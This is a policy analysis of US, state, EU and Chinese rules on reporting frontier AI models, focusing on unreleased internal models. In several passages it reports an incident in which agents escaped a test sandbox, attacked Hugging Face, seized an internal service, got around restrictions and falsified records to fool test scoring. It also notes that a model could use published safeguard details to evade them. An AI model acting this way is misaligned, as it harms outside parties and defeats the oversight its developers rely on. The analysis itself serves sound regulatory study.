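In 2024 the US government could require a developer to report a large model before training began. President Trump ended that requirement in January 2025, and no general federal duty to report has replaced it. Since the summer of 2026 his administration has invited developers to show it their strongest models shortly before release, on terms it has not published.

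### The 2023 order: reports on training

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

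A company had to report:

- any training under way or planned, and how it protected that training from attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of safety tests, including tests of whether the model could help make biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself.

These requirements applied whether or not a model was released. The order also required the owners of very large computing clusters to report their location and capacity. The threshold was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Real training runs are slower. Officials could compare the two sets of reports and ask what a large cluster was being used for if nobody had reported a training run on it.

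The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defense. Unlike a product safety law, it applies even if no one sells the model. It also allows officials to inspect premises and take sworn testimony, although Commerce planned to rely on written answers.

The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. That September, its export-control bureau, BIS, proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would turn the survey into a regular requirement. Every quarter, a company would email BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in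 a row before it could stop emailing BIS.

The answers would have been confidential, because the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defense. BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 large companies, and new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying. It noted that the threshold was higher than the computation used to train all or virtually all models then in use. Even Meta's Behemoth would probably have fallen below it.

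Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the White House formally notified Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The revocation removed the basis for the proposed rule but did not change the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps that law in force, a later president could demand similar reports without new legislation.

### The June 2026 order: an invitation before release

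Trump signed his order on frontier models on June 2, 2026. According to PBS, he had cancelled a signing ceremony planned for May 21 because he disliked the draft, and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline would have given the government 90 days to assess a model. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

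The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

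- ask whether a model still under development meets the definition;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The order sets thirty days as a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply. The period ends when the first partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses or automating AI research, but mediocre at hacking, would not qualify.

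Under the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials can do under that section. A separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days after the order the Commerce Department used export law to force Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as expanding voluntary oversight while stopping short of licensing. In a law firm's analysis, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out that the order sets no penalties, but that companies that decline to take part may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. This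 pressure works best on models that officials know about, since they can hardly disfavor a company for not submitting a model they have never heard of.

### What is known of the August framework

On August 4, three days after the order's deadline, the White House presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Those present agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Most public information about it comes from unnamed sources, including those cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

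According to these accounts, the framework covers models that are closed (the developer does not publish the weights), state of the art and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined what counts as state of the art or as a risk to national security. Several parts of the administration will review the models together. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early versions. The June order, by contrast, lets developers ask about models still under development, so the framework seems to have moved the government's first look closer to release.

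The most unusual reported term would restrict access to a model during its review. Companies would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", in words Nolan quotes from Axios. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, though the quoted words leave this unclear. On that reading, the term would be a rare federal limit on internal deployment.

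If so, the limit could be a burden. Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for 30 days when the company confirmed that outside customers were testing it. A full review before those customers got access would have taken that whole month, so Anthropic would have had to keep most of its staff off the model or make the customers wait. But the limit applies only once a company submits a model. A developer that values a model mainly for its own research could keep using it freely by never submitting it, so the limit may discourage companies from showing officials the models they use most.

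In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed another voluntary accord with Trump. It relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

### One research model under both systems

Suppose a developer decides in December to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, starting on March 1. Only its own researchers will ever use the model.

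Under the rule proposed in 2024, the developer would have to report the run by January 15. If BIS sent its questions the same day, the answers would be due on February 14, two weeks before training began. If the developer made its decision on January 20, just after the deadline, its next report would be due on April 15, about six weeks into training. Frontier runs usually take longer than that, so officials would still hear of the model before it was finished. Later reports would have to include the results of safety tests. These requirements would apply even though the developer planned never to release the model.

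Under the 2026 system, officials would learn of the model only if the developer told them. The developer could ask the NSA whether the model was a covered frontier model, but would have little reason to. The 30-day period is counted back from a release to partners, but this model has no such date and would never be launch-ready.

| | 2023 order and 2024 proposal | 2026 order and August framework, as reported |
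|---|---|---|
| Is taking part compulsory? | Yes | No |
| What brings a model in? | The computation planned for its training | Its hacking ability, if the developer submits it |
| When would officials hear of it? | Usually before training starts | Shortly before release |
| What would they get? | Written answers and test results | Access to the model itself |
| Would they hear of the research model? | Yes | Only if the developer chose to tell them |
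| Would the public? | No | No |

The newer system does have the advantage that officials can test a model themselves, whereas in 2024 they would have depended on the company's description. With a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic always meant to give to partners, they might learn more from a month of hands-on testing than from written answers.

The older system could also miss improvements from later reinforcement learning, because it relied on a compute threshold. The 2024 proposal counted reinforcement learning as training, but it applied the threshold to each "training run" and did not clearly say whether to add a later run's compute to the original's. Outsiders can't tell whether the proposal would have covered OpenAI's Internal Model 1, but the 2026 order didn't require OpenAI to report it.

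### The bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want to make some form of oversight mandatory, but many of their bills would not cover a model that its developer never offers to anyone.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026, goes furthest on this point. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text as introduced, defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations but adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total, which would close the gap in the 2024 proposal. The public would get a report on a model only when the developer deployed it, meaning made it available to others. A new under secretary of commerce would learn more:

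- at least every three months, unless the two sides agreed on another schedule, a large developer would send a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models;
- within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a serious incident had occurred, a developer would report it and state whether it involved internal use;
- at least every six months, licensed outside assessors would report on the largest developers, including their internal use of models.

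Serious incidents include theft of the weights and loss of control of a model. On July 20, OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in, so under this bill its report would have been due by July 23. It might have been due earlier if the July 5 incident, in which agents took over an internal service, counted as a loss of control. The deadline is counted from when a developer learns the relevant facts, so the bill would not have made OpenAI notice the break-in any sooner.

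The research model in the example would probably appear in a quarterly summary, because its developer's staff use it. A powerful model that sat unused in storage might not appear, because the summaries cover only risks from "internal use", even though the bill's definition of catastrophic risk mentions storage. Developers would also have to register with the government and give details of the company and its owners, but they would not have to list their models.

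Another gap is in the definition of a large developer, which must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and also taken in more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing would not qualify. It would have to report serious incidents but not send the quarterly summaries, even though a company with no products is the kind that might keep all its models unreleased.

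The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power could apply to a model still in training.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, promising oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The newsletter Transformer reports that the bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model (*The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). A developer that never planned a release would not need that approval.

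According to the same article, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. On-site evaluators with enough access to a company's systems would be more likely to discover a research model than regulators relying on any reporting form. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

Other bills are narrower. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA a covered model for 30 days, extendable by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only of systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill also excludes incidents during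 structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but that break-in began during a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI did not sell.

| Bill | What sets off its main duty | Would it reach a research model that is never released? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Internal use, serious incidents and release | Yes, if staff use it and the company has enough revenue |
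| MONITOR Act | Release | Probably not |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators working inside the company | Possibly |
| American AI Security Act | Release or deployment | Probably not |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Offering the system to others | No |

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is motivated by the problem of internal models. It would track how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own, and its sponsors note that companies' most advanced systems "are not always the ones the public sees", according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

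None of these bills was law in early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. Democrats will control Congress from January and may find some Republican support, but AP notes that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

### Objections and replies

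The industry's main worry is delay. PBS explains that companies might have found a longer review too burdensome in such a competitive field, and 90 days is a long time when developers replace their best models every few months. The American AI Security Act partly addresses this worry by letting a company go ahead if the government misses its deadline. The worry also hardly applies to a duty to report research models, because they have no launch to delay.

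Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, objects more to the August framework's secrecy than to its length. He told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than Biden's rules. The obvious reply is the June order's clause on licensing, but that clause would reassure companies more if they could read the framework. BIS published its 2024 proposal and asked for comments on the threshold, the schedule and data storage, whereas nobody outside the August meeting had a similar chance to comment on the framework.

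Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger rules, also objects to the secrecy, but for the opposite reason. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," it wrote. Trahan argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can question it. The hacking test itself could reasonably be classified, since attackers could learn from it and developers could train their models to pass or fail it. Those risks do not justify hiding the definitions, the procedure or the rules on employees' access.

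Smaller developers fear that customers will come to prefer models the government has reviewed. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, and companies that publish such models told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit them. Others saw an advantage in facing fewer obstacles. The exclusion matters less for secret models, because publishing a model's weights discloses it, although the developer's staff may have used it for months beforehand.

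The FRONTIER Act's coverage depends on very large spending on AI research, which spares smaller developers most of the paperwork, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But the revenue test, which also protects small firms, would exempt a rich laboratory with no products. Congress could fix this by applying the rules to companies with either high revenue or high spending, though that would also cover some young companies that have raised a lot of money and sold little.

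Advocates of stricter rules have other complaints about the bill. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft it grew out of, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, praised that draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said it did too little to justify overriding state laws. On November 19 Trahan outlined a revised bill that would leave stronger state laws in place. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent assessors, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. This matters particularly for internal models, because officials might read about a growing risk in successive quarterly summaries without being able to order a change.

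The bill would also withhold from the public most of what officials learn. Under the text as introduced, a developer would confidentially report an AI system's escape from its tests. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said that same day that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports, but Congress would get only an annual summary, starting in 2028, with the companies' names removed.

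## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California already requires the largest developers to tell the state about risks from models they use only internally, while Congress is still debating its bills. The California law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect a year later. But SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, and some of the most capable models may be too small for the law to cover.

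### Who SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, which avoids the ambiguity in the 2024 federal proposal. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to, counting the computation they intend to use. The law therefore covers a company once it starts a large enough training run, even if it never releases the model. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

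Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model extensively in-house, protects unreleased weights from theft, and handles internal models that might get around oversight. It does not have to mention any particular model.

The public gets a report on a specific model only when the developer deploys it, which means making it available to a third party. This includes a restricted release to partners, but not access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The two kinds of access can be hard to tell apart. For example, some partners used Claude Mythos Preview for weeks before Anthropic published its system card. If the model was above the threshold and those partners were simply using it, the report was due when they first got access. Anthropic could argue that they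 were helping to evaluate it.

### What the state learns about internal models

In California, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of the catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

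SB 53 specifies very little about what the summary must contain. A developer does not have to name its models, give their training computation or say how many employees use them. In the earlier example of a research model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and meant only for the developer's own staff, California officials would not learn that training had started. They would later receive a summary of any risk assessment, but could read it without realizing that the developer had a new model. As under the FRONTIER Act, a model that nobody was using might not appear at all.

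Arnold and Llerena point out that a company has a reason to make fewer or weaker assessments if it has to report only the ones it makes and the law sets no minimum standard for them. SB 53 limits this incentive somewhat by requiring a company to follow its published framework, but the company writes that framework itself.

The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, as are incident reports and reports from employees. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. The law expressly allows officials to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena object to such restrictions because the summaries are among the most likely sources of national security information, and federal agencies are usually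 better equipped than a state to act on it.

California's attorney general can sue only large frontier developers, for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors stronger rules, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

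### What lawmakers removed

An earlier version of the bill would have made companies' risk assessments of internal models public. Lawmakers replaced this with the confidential summaries, one of many concessions to opponents listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
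- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
- removed general-purpose models below the compute threshold;
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers;
- narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

Lawmakers had good reasons to keep details of internal models confidential, but the state could have published a list of the companies that submitted summaries without revealing those details. Narrowing the definition of an incident is harder to justify, because a near miss can alert officials while they still have time to act.

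### Testing the Hugging Face break-in against the definition

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both duties apply only to incidents involving frontier models. The table is based on the assumption that Internal Model 1 is a frontier model, because OpenAI has not said how much computation it used in training.

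| Kind of incident under SB 53 | What happened at Hugging Face | Did it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed dangers, but the known damage was far below the law's minimum | No |
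| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and falsified records | Arguably not |

The last kind of incident must meet several conditions. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The evidence that they had grew stronger in August, when METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had falsified records to fool the automated scoring of their tests. OpenAI could still argue that a scoring system is not part of its "controls or monitoring".

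SB 53's exclusion covers only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover the break-in. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

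Arnold and Llerena considered the remaining condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The break-in injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. One could reasonably argue that it still met the condition, because hundreds of agents attacked an outside company together without human direction. But a company could plausibly argue that one such attack does not show a materially higher risk of mass casualties, and under SB 53 the company makes the first judgment.

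State officials agreed that no report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so the evidence of falsified records was not yet public. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg in July it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident, though SB 53 probably did not require it to.

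A duty to report would have added little in this case. Counted from July 20, when OpenAI linked its models to the break-in, the deadline would have been August 4, two weeks after the company's public statement. The report has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena therefore want broader reporting rules, covering model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and an agency with the power to demand details. They point out that a company often can't tell whether an incident shows a greater risk until someone has investigated it, so evidence of greater risk should not be a condition for reporting.

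### The vetoed bill, and OpenAI's request

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," and argued that the bill gave the state several ways to act.

According to the committee's summary, SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols in place before training began, including a way to shut a model down completely, and to hire independent auditors. The attorney general could have asked for unredacted records. Penalties would have applied to injuries, property damage and theft. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to assess whether a customer planned to train a covered model, which would have given someone outside the developer a reason to ask about a secret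 training run.

But SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. If Internal Model 1 was below either threshold, the bill would not have covered it. Newsom objected that a law about only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed, is open to the same objection.

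OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. On August 21, 2026, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposal would require developers to monitor these models for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

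The break-in at Hugging Face would fit that description. The incident OpenAI opened on July 5 might not, because the agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own services. A law based on this wording could therefore fail to cover an early warning that occurs entirely inside the company.

Darren Kimura, who runs the software company AI Squared, said the change would raise costs for smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that small companies often could not absorb such costs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Limiting the new duties to large frontier developers would answer most of this objection. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI was amused by OpenAI's account of its past support for the law, but welcomed the request. He wrote that the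 idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers, and that it helped to hear it from OpenAI.

### How many models the threshold misses

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave the clearest evidence yet that the threshold misses important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and that many had used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The figure is therefore broadly comparable with the count in SB 53.

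This does not exempt Anthropic from the law, because one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, even if it never releases that model. Kaplan wrote only about "most" of the released models. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that the Mythos and Fable models could have used more without contradicting his statement.

Even for a company that qualifies, most of the duties apply only to its frontier models.

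| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | Does it apply to a model below 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a risk framework | Large frontier developers | No |
| Publish a report when deploying a model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | No |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No, although the law encourages it |
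| Protect certain employees who report dangers | All frontier developers | Yes, if it is a general-purpose model |

If Anthropic internally used a highly capable model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, it would not legally have to include that model in its summaries to the state or report a serious incident involving it. A company that kept all its models below the threshold would not be a frontier developer.

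A model can also cross the threshold while staff are already using it. Suppose its first training run takes 7 × 10^25 operations and a round of reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10^25, for a total of 9 × 10^25. It is not yet a frontier model under SB 53. A second round of the same size brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the duties begin. Only the developer has the records to show when this happened. SB 53 also does not specify whether to count the computation behind a larger model used as a teacher, so a distilled model could stay below the threshold even if its teacher was far above it.

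The problem will grow as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as Stix and colleagues assumed, a model trained a year from now with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations could match one that needs 10^26 today.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. Only the legislature can adopt its recommendations.

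Kaplan's article suggests alternatives, though it is about voluntary limits for the industry, not SB 53. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that Kaplan favors combining tests of finished models' abilities, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before a developer uses a new model internally to build its successor. A model's abilities are closer to the state's concern than the computation used to train it, but a developer can estimate computation before training starts and can test abilities only once the model exists. A law could use both, requiring early notice based on computation and later covering smaller models based on their test results.

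### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Charnock and colleagues note that the Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use and a published framework that covers those risks. Its treatment of unreleased models is therefore very similar to SB 53's.

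The shorter deadline would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case. If the law had been in force and had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 23 instead of August 4. But Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident the same way, so OpenAI could have made the same argument that no report was due.

The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California had removed a similar requirement from SB 53. The audit requirement could be the most useful difference between the three laws for unreleased models. An auditor with access to a company's records could compare them with what the company told the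 state, and might find a model it had left out.

How much auditors learn will depend on their access and on whether they examine internal use. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, its agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of the company's safeguards from the investigation. An annual audit may also come too late. OpenAI began reinforcement learning on Internal Model 1 in May or June and ended all use of it on July 25, so the model's entire use could have fallen between two audits.

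### What a useful report would contain

Because the state laws leave the contents of internal-use summaries largely open, researchers have proposed their own lists. Charnock and colleagues suggest a wide range of questions about a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They would start with four that they think are valuable to regulators and not too burdensome for companies:

- Which worrying behaviors does the company monitor for, and how would it respond to them?
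- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones, for example in hacking?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its systems for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

Their longer list includes how long models work without human direction, roughly how many employees have access, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to internal models. It also includes scores on a few public tests of the skills needed for AI research.

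Before the Hugging Face break-in, a complete answer to the question about safeguards would have revealed that OpenAI had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but did not use it on its cybersecurity tests. An official could then have asked about that gap.

Even with quarterly reports, the state might not learn of a new model for three months if the developer put it into use the day after sending a report. Charnock and colleagues would therefore require a report whenever internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Maheshwari and colleagues designed their guide so that a single report would satisfy California's law, New York's law and the EU's code of practice. In it, the developer would argue that its model is safe to use internally, generally focusing on the most capable or riskiest one. That would keep reports short, but officials might not learn how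 many other models the company had.

Companies can already publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explains how it covers unreleased models, and it assesses Mythos 5 alongside a model it calls only "Model 2". It also describes how Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally and how it monitors their internal use.

Publication has risks beyond helping competitors and thieves. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could use a description of its safeguards to evade them. A company might also examine its own practices less closely if it had to publish its findings, or cite a competitor's weaker safeguards to justify its own. Sending details to regulators confidentially reduces the first risk and some of the second.

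A developer could understate the risks in a confidential report, and officials would have little to compare it with. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because others can hold their published frameworks against them. This argument is weaker for a confidential summary that only a few state employees may read. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, but the attorney general would need evidence from inside the company to prove a violation.

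## EU and Chinese rules for models that are not on the market

The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold for the most capable models at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. SB 53 expressly covers models that a company uses only internally, but it is unclear whether the EU law does. China's main rules on generative AI clearly exclude such models.

### When the AI Act applies

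The EU AI Act applies to a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. For a system, putting it into service in the EU is enough. A system is a model combined with the software through which people or other programs use it, such as a chatbot or a programming agent.

"Placing on the market" means supplying a model or system in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so giving a model to a single European partner would probably count. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". The Act uses "putting into service" for systems but not for models, which is the source of much of the argument about internal models.

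Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, so a company probably could not rely on it for a trial like the one Microsoft ran on search users in India.

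### Telling the Commission before training ends

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will do so.

Developers usually know early whether a model will cross the threshold, because they book computing power in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore tell them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must report it and explain the calculation. Otherwise, the developer must keep counting through all later training. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a company could in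 good faith expect a model to need 9 × 10^24 operations and end up using almost 1.2 × 10^25. It would have to notify the Commission once its count passed the threshold.

The duty to notify could reveal some shelved models. A company planning a training run as large as that of Meta's Behemoth, roughly five times the compute threshold, would have to notify the Commission even if it later dropped the model. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

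The weak point is the definition of who must notify. The Act requires a "provider" to do so, and defines a provider as a company that develops a model and places it on the market. The Commission's guidance on the first months of the rules likewise refers to companies that train a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. A developer that plans a European release must therefore notify early, but one that plans no release has a good argument that it never has to.

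### Whether internal use is enough

On the simplest reading, the Act does not cover internal models. Its rules for models start when a company places one on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as the use does not affect people's rights.

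Pistillo (2025) sets out the case for the opposite reading in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. Employees usually use a model through a system that gives it tools, data and permissions. If staff in the EU use that system, the company has arguably put it into service for its own use there. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. On this reading, the Act would cover most internal models that staff in the EU use.

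Pistillo, who works at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, also considers the broader argument that supplying a model to one's own staff is a commercial activity and so places the model on the market. He concedes that this strains the ordinary meaning of the words and would remove most of the difference between the Act's two terms. His better point is that, if the simple reading were right, the Act could cover an internal system built on a weak, specialized model but not one built on the company's most powerful general-purpose model.

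The argument from Recital 97 is plausible but not secure. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, and the articles mention only placing models on the market. The recital also contains the exemption for internal processes, which applies "in any case".

The Commission takes a middle position. Its guidelines list internal use as an example of placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The guidelines do not define "essential". A model that writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe would probably count as essential, and one that only proves theorems probably would not. The hardest case is a model that helps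 design its successor, because the product it is essential to does not exist yet.

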